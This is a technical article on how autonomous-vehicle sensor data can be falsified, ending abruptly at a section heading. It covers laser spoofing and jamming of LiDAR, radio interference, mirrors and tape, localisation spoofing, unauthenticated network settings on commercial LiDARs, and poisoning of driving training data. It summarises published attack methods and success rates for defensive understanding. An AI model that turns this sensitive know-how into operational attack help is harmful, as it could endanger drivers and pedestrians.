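# Sensor Data Integrity in Autonomous Vehicles: Tampering at Capture, Networked LiDAR and Poisoned Training Data

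## How driving data gets from the sensor to a training set

Autonomous vehicles drive using measurements from their own sensors, chiefly cameras, radar and LiDAR, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Developers also keep some of these measurements, label them and train later versions of the driving software on them. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025, later revised) puts Tesla's stock of supervised driving data in early 2026 at over 9 billion miles. Someone who falsifies a measurement at capture may therefore mislead the car on the road and, months later, other cars whose software was trained on the recording. Which safeguards help depends on the step at which the false data enters, and the steps are easiest to follow for a single LiDAR measurement.

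### From laser pulse to point cloud

A LiDAR fires a pulse of infrared light lasting a few nanoseconds (billionths of a second) and starts timing. The light reaches a surface and scatters, and a small part of it comes back to a detector. If the round trip takes a time t, the distance r is

r = ct/2

where c is the speed of light, about 300 million metres a second, and the 2 is there because the light covers the distance twice. An object at 50 m returns light after about 334 nanoseconds. An error of 1 nanosecond in the timing shifts the measured distance by 15 cm, and an error of 20 nanoseconds shifts it by 3 m, close to the width of a traffic lane. The chip maker Allegro MicroSystems, in *Lidar Effective Range*, gives the formula with one more factor, dividing by the refractive index of whatever the light passes through. In air that correction comes to about 1.5 cm at 50 m.

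Each reflection that the sensor detects is called a return and yields one measured point. A single pulse can give several returns, for instance when the edge of the beam hits a fence post and the rest continues to a wall, and many sensors keep the two strongest. A pulse can also give no return, because the surface absorbed the light or let it through, or because nothing was in range. Kim and Kaur (2024), in *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception*, point out that a LiDAR treats all of these cases as an absence of objects. *Lidar Data*, the packet documentation from the American LiDAR maker Ouster, specifies a range of zero when the sensor detects nothing. An attacker who hides a pedestrian by suppressing returns therefore doesn't need to forge any data, because the sensor records the same entry as it would for an empty road.

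All this happens inside the sensor's housing, where the data is also first processed. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2026) describes how embedded processors condition the signal, filter it and pack the results for transmission. The sensor's firmware, the program that does this, sends the measurements out in packets, the units in which a network carries data, along with information such as timestamps and a serial number. An Ouster sensor with 128 channels, turning ten times a second and measuring at 2,048 angles per turn, makes about 2.6 million measurements a second. In the default format, that is about 254 megabits a second, or roughly 114 gigabytes per hour of driving.

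On the vehicle's computer, driver software (the program that reads one particular kind of device) turns ranges into positions. It combines each range r with the horizontal angle α and the vertical angle ε of the beam:

x = r cos ε cos α, y = r cos ε sin α, z = r sin ε

The conversion also includes small corrections for the sensor's geometry. The set of 3D points from one sweep is called a point cloud. Ouster supplies a software kit that reads the packet stream, converts it to 3D points and can save the packets to a file.

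The ingestion point is the stage at which the vehicle's computer or recorder first accepts sensor output as data. It matters because few later steps check that data. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle perception, describes the driving pipeline as relying on trust, with each module assuming that the previous module's output is correct.

*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) describes the next steps in Apollo, the open-source driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo used a map to discard points away from the road and sorted the remaining points, out to 60 m by default, into a grid of 512 by 512 cells. It computed eight features for each cell, including the number of points and the height of the tallest. A neural network then estimated the probability that each cell belonged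 to an obstacle. Apollo grouped cells with a probability above 0.5 into clusters and turned clusters that passed a further threshold into boxes. A tracker linked the boxes from one sweep to the next to estimate each obstacle's speed. Prediction and planning software then used the list of obstacles to decide whether to stop, yield or change lane. Many newer systems combine these stages in one trained model that goes from sensor input to driving action, which makes them more dependent on the quality of their training data.

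Cameras and radar also feed the pipeline. A camera passively records the light that falls on a grid of pixels, capturing colour and fine texture. Software has to estimate distance from the image, which it does less well than a LiDAR measures it. Radar sends out radio waves, measures distance from the echo, and gets an object's speed from the change in the echo's frequency. Most advanced systems combine data from several sensors, a step called fusion. Guesmi and Shafique (2024) write in *Navigating Threats* that fusion assumes at least one sensor will be reliable under most conditions. This assumption is reasonable for fog or darkness, but weaker against an attacker who chooses which sensor to deceive.

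### From recorder to training set

The data path splits at the recorder. Live perception uses each sweep within a fraction of a second before processing the next one, while the recorder keeps its own copy. False data reaches both live perception and the recording if it enters before the split, but only one of them if it enters afterward.

Developers don't keep all the data a car's sensors produce. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) uses the term Big Data for the older practice, in which the car records large volumes and engineers filter them later on central servers. The paper proposes making the selection in the car, which would keep a stretch of driving only if it meets some condition. The condition can be a threshold on a raw signal, like those crash recorders use to detect an accident, or the presence of something recognisable, such as a particular type of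 object. It can also be a discrepancy between expected and observed behaviour, as in shadow mode, where new software runs in the background without controlling the car and engineers look at where it would have acted differently from the driver.

Developers also rank what they have collected. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, condense common practice into a score for the value of a scene s:

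V(s) = w₁R(s) + w₂U(s) + w₃D(s)

Here R is how dangerous the scene is, U is how uncertain the current model is about it, D is how far it lies from the existing training data, and the w's are weights. The score is a sensible way to find rare events, but it has no term for whether the event took place. A phantom obstacle that makes a car brake hard on an empty road would probably score high on all three measures, so this selection process may pick falsified scenes at a higher rate than genuine, routine ones.

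The data is then labelled with boxes around objects, the class of each object, lane positions and, increasingly, the reason for a driving decision. Human annotators do this accurately but slowly. Models can label data at scale, but they make mistakes that Abbaspour and colleagues call unpredictable, which makes human review slow as well. Current practice uses both humans and models. *DriveFoundry* (2026), a system for developing driving models and their data together, combines fixed rules, predictions from a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text) and human correction. It feeds the verified corrections back into the labelling model.

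Automatic labelling can give falsified data a matching label even if the attacker has no access to the labelling process, because the labelling model works from much the same sensor data as the car did. If false points resemble a vehicle closely enough, the model will put a box around them and mark it "vehicle". A person who compares the point cloud with the camera image might notice the error, if that scene is one that people check.

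Finally, the developers divide the labelled scenes into a training set, a development set for tuning, and a test set. Abbaspour and colleagues warn against leakage, which occurs when neighbouring frames from one drive end up in both the training and test sets and inflate the model's score. The same mistake could put frames from a falsified drive in both sets, and the model would then score well for having learned the false data. After training, the developers install the new model in the cars, the cars record where it fails, and the cycle starts again.

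### What a valid signature establishes

Four properties of trustworthy data are easy to confuse. Data are accurate if they match the scene, for example if there was an object at 50 m when the sensor reported one there. They have integrity if nobody has altered them since a stated moment, such as when the packet left the sensor. They are authentic if they come from the device named as their source, and fresh if they are current rather than a replayed recording. If someone resends a packet from yesterday's drive today, it still has integrity and authenticity and lacks only freshness. A LiDAR whose mounting has been knocked out of position produces data that are fresh, authentic and unaltered but inaccurate.

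Engineers' tools for checking data differ mainly in who could have produced a valid result. A checksum is a short number computed from the data by a public rule. The receiver recomputes it and compares the two numbers to detect accidental damage in transit. This does not stop an attacker, who can change the data and compute a new checksum. A cryptographic hash is also a short value computed by a public rule, from data of any length, but finding two different inputs with the same hash is infeasible in practice. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its guideline on cryptographic standards, nevertheless advises against relying on a hash alone, because an attacker who can replace the data can usually replace the hash beside it. A hash helps when the reference value is stored where the attacker cannot reach it.

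A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag computed from the data and a secret key. Nobody without the key can produce a valid tag for altered data, but anyone who can check a tag can also create one. If a LiDAR and two computers share a key, a valid MAC shows only that one of the three made the message. With a digital signature, the sender signs with a private key and anyone can verify with the matching public key, so an outside investigator can establish which key signed a recording. Signatures take more computing than MACs, which matters when a sensor takes millions of measurements a second. Packets from Ouster's sensors end in a checksum by default and in a MAC in the mode for functional-safety applications.

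None of these tools alone proves that a packet is recent, because an old packet's tag stays valid. The sender has to include a counter or timestamp in the protected data, and the receiver has to check it.

Signatures also do not make data accurate. Suppose that false light reaches a LiDAR 334 nanoseconds after a pulse, on an empty road. The sensor correctly computes a distance of 50 m from what it detected and signs the result. The signature will verify on the vehicle's computer, after upload and in the archive years later, although there was never an object. NIST states that MACs detect changes made between the creation of the tag and the check, but not earlier errors. Hallyburton and Pajic make a similar point about firmware, where a valid signature shows that the program is authentic but not whether it is benign. A signature therefore proves that somebody with the key signed the data and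 that the data have not changed since. Its value depends on how early in the path the data are signed and on what the signer could detect.

### Where an attacker can stand

The useful distinction between attackers is where on the path they have access.

| Position | What the attacker can change | What signing in the sensor would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the car | The light, radio waves or objects that the sensor measures | Nothing, since the sensor signs the false measurement |
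| On the car's network | Packets on their way to the computer; sensor settings, if the sensor accepts them unchecked | Altered and invented packets; repeated ones if the receiver checks a counter or time |
| Inside the sensor | Any measurement, before it leaves the housing | Nothing, if the malicious code acts before signing |
| In storage or the dataset supply | Recordings, labels, the choice of scenes | Altered recordings, if someone kept the signatures and checks them; not altered labels |

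An attacker outside the car interferes with the physical signal that the sensor measures. Cao and colleagues stress that such an attack does not touch the processing or transmission of the digital measurement, so protecting the network does not stop it. The attacker usually has to aim well, stay synchronised with the sensor and keep interfering for as long as the effect is needed. An attacker on the network avoids those constraints but needs access, and proper authentication removes most of the opportunity. To run code inside the sensor, an attacker needs to compromise it only once beforehand, during manufacturing, an update or maintenance. Hallyburton and Pajic note that one compromised firmware image could affect a whole production run. An attacker with access to stored data may be a labelling contractor, a supplier of recordings or an intruder in the archive, and does not need to go near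 a vehicle.

Data poisoning is the alteration of training data so that the resulting model performs worse or behaves as an attacker wants. In its classification of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) treats control over part of the training data, by adding or changing examples, as a separate capability from control over the labels. A backdoor is a learned fault that appears only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present. The model behaves normally without it, so ordinary test scores may not reveal the fault. According to NIST, backdoor poisoning requires the attacker to place the trigger in both the training data and, later, the finished model's input. For a driving model, the second step means getting the trigger into what a car's sensors measure on the road.

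A sensor error harms the car as it drives under different conditions from those in which it harms later models. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences and maps how an error can lead to an accident. The error has to survive fusion with data from the other sensors. To mislead the tracker it has to recur over several sweeps, and to set off braking or a collision it has to end up close to the car, either in fact or in the car's prediction. Many errors don't meet these conditions. The map assumes separate modules for perception, prediction and planning, so it applies only loosely to cars that run a single end-to-end model.

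A recorder applies none of these tests, so a phantom that lasted one sweep, and that the tracker rightly dropped, is still in the file. Such phantoms can harm a later model only if enough of them get through selection and labelling in a form that changes what the model learns. An attack can therefore fail on the road but leave data that could poison a model, or cause a crash and leave a recording that nobody ever trains on. Someone who tampers only with the archive cannot affect the car during the recorded drive. An attacker outside the car, on its network or inside its sensor can reach both the live system and the recorder, provided the false data enter before the data path splits between them.

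## False measurements created outside the sensor

After firing a pulse, a LiDAR waits for light of the right wavelength to return. Velodyne's VLP-16, an older model used in most of the early research, waits about 667 nanoseconds, long enough for light to reach an object 100 m away and return. A simple sensor cannot distinguish its own echo from another laser's pulse that arrives in the same window. It calculates a distance from whichever pulse it accepts, even when its software and network connection are working correctly. Researchers have exploited this to add objects to a point cloud, remove them and blind the sensor. They have also corrupted measurements with radio waves, mirrors and adhesive tape. None of these attacks requires malicious firmware, although light can also be used to activate such firmware.

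### Adding objects

The simplest attack is a relay, in which a device catches the LiDAR's pulses and sends them back. Petit and colleagues demonstrated it in 2015 and, according to Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, could add at least 200 points. If the device is at a distance d and takes a time δ to respond, the sensor measures

r = d + cδ/2

Because δ cannot be negative, the false object always appears in the same direction as the attacker but farther away. This limits the attack's usefulness, since the car would normally have more reason to react to the attacker than to the false object.

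To make a phantom appear closer than the attacking device, the attacker's pulse must reach the sensor sooner than a relayed pulse could, so the attacker must predict when the sensor will fire next. This is possible with the VLP-16 because it fires in a fixed sequence. In 2017, Shin and colleagues used a light detector to find where the sensor was in its sequence, then timed false pulses to fit the following cycles. They placed about ten false points this way.

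Cao and colleagues reproduced the attack in 2019 and found that it did not fool Apollo. Their equipment could add points only within a horizontal angle of 8°, too narrow for a car a few metres ahead, and none of the shapes they tried registered as an obstacle. They then used optimisation to search for point positions that the laser could physically produce and that would make the neural network more likely to report an obstacle about 5 m in front of the car. Standard optimisation succeeded in only 30% of cases because it often settled on a placement that was better than similar ones but still poor. Sampling widely from the possible placements as well raised the success rate to about 75%. In Apollo's simulator, the false obstacle made a moving car brake hard and kept another car stationary at an intersection. The attack required full knowledge of the network, and few companies publish those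 details.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, found that detection networks can mistake a few false LiDAR points for a car because of occlusion, the blocking of one object by another. A car partly hidden behind another appears as a sparse cluster of points, and detection networks learn to accept such clusters. The three network designs in the study accepted them even directly ahead of the sensor, with nothing blocking the view. Sun and colleagues therefore copied the point patterns of partly hidden cars. With 60 points and no access to the networks, they got all three to report a nearby car in about 80% of attempts, using some 15,000 point clouds from KITTI, a public driving dataset. A real car at the same distance would return about 2,000 points. Software can therefore check whether a sparse cluster has an object in front of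 it that would explain the missing points.

Both teams measured what their lasers could do to a real sensor, then used software to add the false points to recordings. Their success rates are therefore better evidence of how detection networks respond to false points than of how an attack would work on a car in traffic.

### Removing objects and blinding the sensor

Most LiDARs discard measurements below a minimum distance because timing errors make them unreliable. *You Can't See Me* (2022) used this filter to hide objects. The attacker times false echoes to appear to come from just outside the sensor's housing and makes the sensor prioritise them over the genuine ones. The sensor then discards the false points, having already lost the genuine ones. According to Sato and colleagues, the attack removed about 4,000 points, enough to hide a pedestrian.

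This method again requires predicting the sensor's pulses, whereas blinding does not. Shin and colleagues had blinded a receiver with a strong continuous beam, but hid only a 41 by 42 cm metal plate, for less than four seconds. Sato and colleagues instead fired pulses rapidly enough to interfere with every measurement in the part of the scene they covered. If the attack pulses are a time T apart, the first one arrives at a random moment within T of the sensor's own pulse, so the false distance falls anywhere between 0 and cT/2. The surface of an object then appears as scattered points. In an outdoor test, five real cars disappeared from Apollo's detector output for more than ten seconds.

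The scattered points make this attack easier to notice than a clean gap, but recovering the scene is much harder. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the jammed points as statistically indistinguishable from genuine returns, with nothing left in the point cloud from which to rebuild the scene. An engineer could therefore see that part of a sweep is noise but not what stood there. The paper's method uses the full waveform, the complete record of light intensity over time from which the sensor normally extracts only the peaks, so it would not work on an archive that kept only point clouds.

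### Random timing and coded pulses

Newer LiDARs have two features that hinder attackers, both of which manufacturers added to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with each other. Timing randomisation varies the interval between pulses, so an attacker who has watched the sensor still can't predict the next pulse. An unforeseen shift of 100 nanoseconds moves a false point by 15 m. Pulse coding, which many papers call pulse fingerprinting, sends a recognisable pattern, such as two pulses with a varying gap between them. The sensor accepts an echo only if its pattern matches.

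Sato and colleagues assembled nine commercial LiDARs, three older and six newer, and reported point counts for seven. With improved optics, they added more than 6,500 points across an angle of over 80° to the output of the VLP-16, the sensor used in nearly all earlier studies. They could draw a complete car, so they no longer had to exploit a weakness in the detection network. Individual points were off by about 10 cm, and the whole shape shifted by about 35 cm between sweeps. The VLP-16 was the most vulnerable of the seven sensors and the only one on which they could choose the shape. On Velodyne's VLP-32c, also an older model, each false pulse produced a pair of points at the same distance because the sensor fires two lasers at once.

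The five newer sensors gave very different results. A Livox Horizon, which randomises its timing, recorded over 19,000 scattered false points. A Hesai XT32, which codes its pulses, recorded 113. An Ouster OS1-32 recorded only 28, but it works at an unusual wavelength that the attack laser didn't match, so the low number is weak evidence of how well it would resist a suitable laser.

To test the effect on perception, the team applied the measured errors to a simulated car in KITTI scenes. They counted an injection as successful if the detector reported any object overlapping the target area. Without randomised timing, injections succeeded 80% to 100% of the time against five detectors trained on KITTI. With randomised timing, the average success rates fell to between 16% and 34%. Larger random shifts did not always help more. One detector, PointPillars, reported the phantom in 2% of cases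 with the smallest shifts tested and 60% with the largest.

The training data made an even bigger difference. Sato and colleagues trained versions of PointPillars on five datasets and tested them against the same range of random shifts. The version trained on Apollo's data detected the phantom in 10% of cases on average, and the one trained on Waymo's in 16%. The versions trained on the public datasets Lyft and nuScenes detected it in 90% and 100%, and could classify as few as ten points as a car. The choice of training data can therefore cancel the benefit of a better sensor.

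Coding pulses at the XT32's level cut the average success of removal attacks by 63%, but that of injection attacks by only 3%. About a hundred false pulses still matched the code by chance. That is enough points to suggest a car if they form the shape of one, but deleting that many from a real car leaves most of it visible. Longer codes would be harder to match, but they need more pulses, and eye-safety rules limit laser power. Doubling the number of pulses at the same strength doubles the power, while weakening each pulse shortens the sensor's range.

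Both features act on the light before the sensor records a measurement. A digital signature or MAC is applied afterwards, so it protects only what the sensor recorded, including any phantoms and gaps.

### Attacks on a moving car

*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on a LiDAR mounted on the roof of a car approaching at up to 60 km/h, starting from about 110 m away. Earlier physical tests had left reasonable doubt that spoofing would work on a road, because their ranges were 1 to 15 m and the sensors stood still, moved at 5 km/h or less, or travelled alongside the attacker. The main difficulty had been aiming. Software that looked for the sensor in ordinary camera images failed at 10 m, but detecting the LiDAR's own infrared light revealed its position at more than 100 m.

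The team also found a way around pulse coding. A sensor has to allow some error, τ, when it compares the gap between two returning pulses with the gap it sent. If the attack pulses are a time T apart, the chance of a match is

p = min(1, τ/T)

Faster pulses match more often, but they overheat the laser and weaken its light. The new attack used fast pulses only while the sensor was scanning the object to be hidden, so the laser had time to cool. In static tests, it removed all the points in the chosen area from a Hesai AT128 and 96% from the XT32. The earlier method had removed about 20% at best.

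In the driving tests, a person drove the car along a closed road past a pedestrian standing 2 m to the side of the lane. The team made four runs at each of six speeds. The table gives the share of measurements at 60 km/h in which the attack hid the pedestrian, and the share in which the detector missed the pedestrian without an attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon, attacked | Livox Horizon, normal misses | Hesai AT128, attacked | Hesai AT128, normal misses |
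|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

The evidence against the Horizon, which randomises its timing but does not code its pulses, is strong. The pedestrian stayed hidden until the car was about 20 m away, which is the braking distance at 60 km/h before allowing for reaction time. The evidence against the AT128, which codes its pulses, is weaker. The attack clearly worked beyond 40 m, but between 20 and 30 m the detector missed the pedestrian just as often without it. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop at short range to their receiver, which sometimes failed to pick up the LiDAR's light and so didn't trigger the attack. They expect better equipment to fix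 this. Until someone demonstrates this, pulse coding looks like an obstacle at the distances where a car has to decide whether to brake.

Adding false objects at driving speed worked only against a sensor with predictable timing. The team projected a false wall in front of a VLP-32c on a car moving at 60 km/h and placed an average of about 1,000 points on the wall at 20 to 30 m. They did not connect this car to driving software, so they tested driving responses on a small self-driving vehicle with the same older sensor, running the open-source driving system Autoware.ai. Travelling at up to 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. At up to 5 km/h, it drove into an inflatable car that the attack had hidden, although it had stopped 7 m short of the same obstacle when there was no attack.

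None of the published tests discussed here combines high speed, a recent sensor and a self-driving car. The attack equipment was expensive and tracked the target only horizontally, on a straight, flat road with the sensor's height known in advance. Commercial robotaxis may also have their own protections. Cameras and radar could detect a pedestrian missing from the point cloud, but Sato and colleagues consider current sensor fusion far from sufficient as a defence. They recommend newer LiDARs with stronger randomisation and coding, and software that detects jamming and slows the car down.

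A roadside attack like this would leave only a few seconds of false data in one car's recording, so the attacker would have to repeat it on many drives to affect many scenes.

### Interference with the electronics

Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PhantomLiDAR*, used radio waves to interfere with a LiDAR's electronics rather than its optics. The wires and circuit tracks inside a LiDAR act as unintended aerials, so a strong signal at a suitable frequency induces a voltage in them. In the receiving circuit, this voltage can shift the electrical peak that marks the arrival of an echo. The team moved points by up to 10 cm this way, but the shift had little effect when they simulated it on KITTI data, where five object detectors kept more than 92% of their normal accuracy score. A stronger signal can drown out the real echo.

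Interference also disrupted the sensor's self-monitoring. The VLP-16's reported temperature, normally around 40°C, swung between −200°C and 150°C, which led its fault-handling program to treat good points as invalid. False readings from the component that tracks the motor's rotation made two older models shut down completely, and someone then had to restart the sensor by hand. The team also used carefully timed signals to add over 16,000 points to a VLP-16's data and, in a separate test, to draw the shape of a pedestrian.

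Jin and colleagues removed points from all five LiDARs they tested, including three that code their pulses. Pulse coding did not prevent this because the interference bypassed the light path, although those three lost only part of the point cloud. Distance is the main limit. The attack hid a car from at most 5.5 m away, and the shutdown worked only within 30 to 50 cm. It needed little aiming, since from 1 m away the antenna could point 35° to one side and still hide the target. Price is also a smaller barrier than distance, as the team reproduced three of the four effects with $168 worth of parts. In trials with a VLP-16 on a car moving at less than 10 km/h, a following attacker stayed hidden in 436 of 500 frames, and a stationary one at the roadside in 167 of 200. The team has not tried the attack on a commercial self-driving car.

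Shielding and electrical filters reduce the interference but add some expense and complexity. Jin and colleagues also suggest updating the standards for testing LiDARs against it. Another inexpensive precaution is to record the sensor's diagnostic output along with the point cloud, because the impossible temperatures appear in that output and would be evidence that something was wrong.

### Mirrors, tape and camera light

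An attacker can also use mirrors to redirect the sensor's own light, as Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) do in *Seeing is Deceiving*. A pulse that hits a mirror changes direction, reflects off whatever it meets and returns by the same path. The sensor calculates the point's position as if the light had travelled straight, so it places the point somewhere behind the mirror. Depending on its angle, a mirror can hide a real object or make a false one appear. Random timing and coded pulses can't prevent this, because the returning pulse is the sensor's own and carries the right code.

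Researchers from Munich presented another passive method, the Perspective-Shift Attack, at the VehicleSec symposium in August 2026. The attacker sticks a particular kind of tape over a LiDAR or camera, according to Laskov (2026) in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*. He considers the attack capable of serious damage in future but gives no success rates. A LiDAR calculates a point's position from the direction in which it sent the pulse, so anything on the cover that bends the light by 1° would make an object 50 m away appear almost 0.9 m to the side. A camera behind the same tape would make a similar error, so comparing the two sensors might not reveal the problem if both were covered.

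Having to touch the car restricts the attacker, but both sensors are on the outside, where anyone can reach them. A roadside laser affects a few seconds of driving, while unnoticed tape would distort every frame of every recording until somebody removed it. This makes tape potentially more useful for poisoning a dataset than the far more sophisticated laser equipment. Inspecting and cleaning the sensors before each recording drive is an obvious remedy.

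A scratch on a camera's lens or lens cover can spread a bright light into a streak across the image, yet look harmless the rest of the time. Pulsed light is a particular problem for high-dynamic-range cameras, which merge exposures of different lengths so that a dark tunnel and its bright exit are both visible. A quick flash may fall within one exposure and miss the next, so the merged image can contain brightness or colours that no single exposure would have shown. Ordinary LED lamps cause flicker in this way, and an attacker who timed flashes to the camera's exposures could in principle choose when the fault appears.

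### False positions and the maps made from them

Many self-driving cars also use LiDAR to work out where they are. In a process called scan matching, the software compares the latest sweep with a stored map and looks for the position and heading at which the two fit best. False points can pull the best fit away from the true position even if no detector mistakes them for an object. The danger depends on the surroundings. Between two long, plain walls, for instance, scan matching determines the car's position across the road much more precisely than its position along it, because a sweep taken a few metres farther on looks almost the same.

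*SLAMSpoof* (2025) introduces a score for how vulnerable scan matching is to false points, and uses it to guide an attack. It reports the first real-world attack of this kind on a LiDAR-equipped robot travelling a long distance. *WIP* (Tanaka, Nomoto and colleagues, 2025), a work-in-progress paper, examines why the normal distributions transform, a widely used form of scan matching, is vulnerable. This method divides the map into cells and describes the points in each cell by their average position and spread. The paper notes that the security of localisation has been studied too little, particularly in cars that combine LiDAR with other sensors. A satellite receiver or wheel sensor may expose a sudden jump in position, but a slow drift would be harder to spot.

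A false position can damage a recording even when every measured distance is correct. Mapping software places each sweep at the car's estimated position. If that estimate is off by half a metre, every kerb, lane marking and parked car in the sweep is misplaced by the same amount. Overlapping recordings from other drives may reveal the mismatch, but on a road that only one car has surveyed, the error can go straight into the map and mislead later cars whose sensors nobody has attacked.

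## Networked LiDAR: packets and settings that can be altered

Attackers can use lasers, mirrors and tape to change what a LiDAR measures, but they can also alter the data on its way to the car's computer. Many LiDARs send their data over Ethernet, the type of wired network found in offices. Each has a network address, streams its measurements to a receiver and accepts settings, often through a web page stored on the sensor. Somebody with access to that network may be able to read the measurements, send false ones or change how the sensor works, without aiming anything at a moving car.

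### Packets without a proven sender

LiDARs usually stream their data with the User Datagram Protocol (UDP). Each packet carries a destination address and a port number, which identifies the program on the receiving computer that the data are for. The sender doesn't set up a connection, wait for confirmation or resend lost packets. This suits a LiDAR because the scene has already changed by the time a late packet arrives.

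UDP does not verify who sent a packet. The sender fills in the source address, so another device can put the LiDAR's address on its own packets, and they will look genuine unless a switch or firewall filters them out. Ouster's packets also contain the sensor's serial number, but the number isn't secret, since it appears on a sticker on top of the sensor and in its network name. According to Ouster's *Host Networking*, the sensor can also announce its serial number and firmware version on the local network.

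The 64-bit checksum on a standard Ouster packet would miss random damage only about once in 18 billion billion cases, but Ouster publishes the formula, so an attacker can recompute the checksum after altering a packet. The message authentication code (MAC) in the functional-safety mode is harder to forge. The strength of that protection depends on how the sensor and the receiver obtain their shared key, which Ouster's packet documentation does not explain.

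The Pandar40P, an older sensor from the Chinese manufacturer Hesai, broadcasts its packets to every device on the local network, so any of those devices can record the complete point cloud. The packets can include a sequence number, which reveals lost packets, but they have no field for a signature or MAC. Hesai's *Pandar128E3X 128 Channel Mechanical LiDAR User Manual* describes a later sensor whose packet format adds a 32-byte security field and a marker that shows whether a packet contains a digital signature.

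The name is a little misleading, because the field seems to work like a MAC. The user enters a secret that the sensor and the receiver share, and the two exchange random numbers to calculate a session key. Since both ends can calculate that key, the field probably could not prove to an outsider which of them had produced a recording. Anyone checking the recording years later would also need that session's key. The field is present only if the user has switched signing on, and the packets are still broadcast, so signing doesn't keep them private.

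### The cost of checking every packet

The amount of data a LiDAR produces might seem a reason not to check all of it. Older 64-channel sensors from Ouster send packets of 12,608 bytes. At 128 packets per sweep and ten sweeps a second, that comes to

12,608 bytes × 8 bits × 128 × 10 ≈ 129 million bits per second

This matches the capacity of about 129 megabits a second that Ouster (2019) told customers to provide, and it exceeds the Pandar40P's 100-megabit connection. Ouster's newest model, the 256-channel OS1-MAX, needs about 507 megabits a second, or 674 if it reports two returns per pulse.

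The receiver has about 0.8 milliseconds to process each packet of 1,024 measurements from the 64-channel sensor. That should be enough time to check a MAC, because the stream is about 16 megabytes a second and an ordinary processor core can compute a common cryptographic hash over hundreds of megabytes a second. In Ouster's format, the MAC doesn't make the packets longer, because it occupies space that the standard format mostly leaves empty. Creating a digital signature for each packet, or 1,280 a second, would be a much heavier load, particularly for the small processor inside a sensor.

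These packets are also too large for a standard Ethernet frame, which carries up to 1,500 bytes. The network has to split each packet into nine pieces unless engineers have set it up for larger frames. The receiver can't check the packet until all nine pieces have arrived. If one goes missing, the whole packet is lost, leaving a 2.8° gap in the sweep.

Driver software can check the format of the data, for instance by counting the points and timing the packets. These checks catch faults and careless forgeries, but an attacker who knows the format can plan around them. Judging whether the measurements are plausible takes far more work. The sensor makes 1.3 million of them a second, and whether a distance makes sense depends on its neighbours, earlier sweeps and the other sensors.

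### Settings that the network can reach

To tamper with packets in transit, an attacker has to alter them continuously, whereas a changed setting stays changed. Ouster's *API Reference Overview* lists requests that let software change the address to which the sensor sends its measurements, switch the sensor between normal operation and standby, restart it, alter its network connection and install new firmware. One published example changes the scanning mode and the data destination in a single request, sent over unencrypted HTTP without a password. Ouster's *Quick Start Guide* describes a button that saves the current settings so that the sensor loads them every time it starts.

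Putting a LiDAR on standby deprives the car of its point cloud, which driving software should notice at once. Changing the destination of its packets does this too, but it also sends the measurements to another device, which could alter them and pass them on. Protecting the settings therefore helps to protect the packets, because an attacker who wants to change genuine packets without access to the settings has to control something on the path between the sensor and the computer, such as a network switch.

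Some settings can falsify the scene without any forged packets. Ouster sensors can restrict the horizontal angles they report, and they have an adjustable minimum range. If someone sets a sensor to omit a sector ahead of the car, the packets still come from that sensor, and a MAC on them would be valid. Ouster's format marks columns outside the permitted angles as invalid, so the receiver can detect the restriction if its software reads that marker, but engineers must also have decided how the car should respond. Other settings select the sensor's time source and could be used to falsify timestamps, and a firmware upload could install malicious code.

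Ouster's *Secure Mode* states that, by default, anyone can configure the sensor without authentication. An example without a password wouldn't prove this on its own, since writers often leave out such details. Firmware 4.0 added Secure Mode, which an administrator can switch on to require a login and HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP. Guests can then only read the configuration, operators can also change it, and only administrators can install firmware or turn Secure Mode off.

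Two options can undo much of this. With the reset policy set to "relaxed", which Ouster intends for development, anybody on the network can switch Secure Mode off without logging in. Ouster recommends the "strict" policy for production, but its sample request for enabling Secure Mode uses "relaxed", so a developer who copies the sample leaves the sensor exposed to this. The other option keeps plain HTTP available alongside HTTPS so that older software still works. The quick start guide still says the web interface does not support HTTPS, which presumably describes older firmware or a sensor without Secure Mode enabled.

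Sensors already on the road may never get these protections. Ouster's *Changelog* dates firmware 4.0 to 1 July 2026 and restricts it to Rev8, the newest hardware generation, and later ones, so Rev7 and earlier sensors have to stay on older firmware. Those sensors have had some improvements. Ouster's *Firmware 3.2* lists firewall configurations among its security changes and drops an older command interface, which in 2019 accepted settings as unencrypted text. The same release lets the sensor send measurements through routers to several receivers at once, which is convenient for large installations but could extend the data beyond the local network.

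Ouster's *Introducing the REV8 OS Family* describes the new sensors as "cybersecure to ISO 21434", the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. The standard mainly governs how a company identifies and manages risks, so this description doesn't show whether a customer has turned Secure Mode on. The upload instructions don't specify whether a sensor verifies a manufacturer's signature on new firmware. It may still do so, but a buyer would have to ask Ouster or test it.

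### Flooding and rewriting the stream

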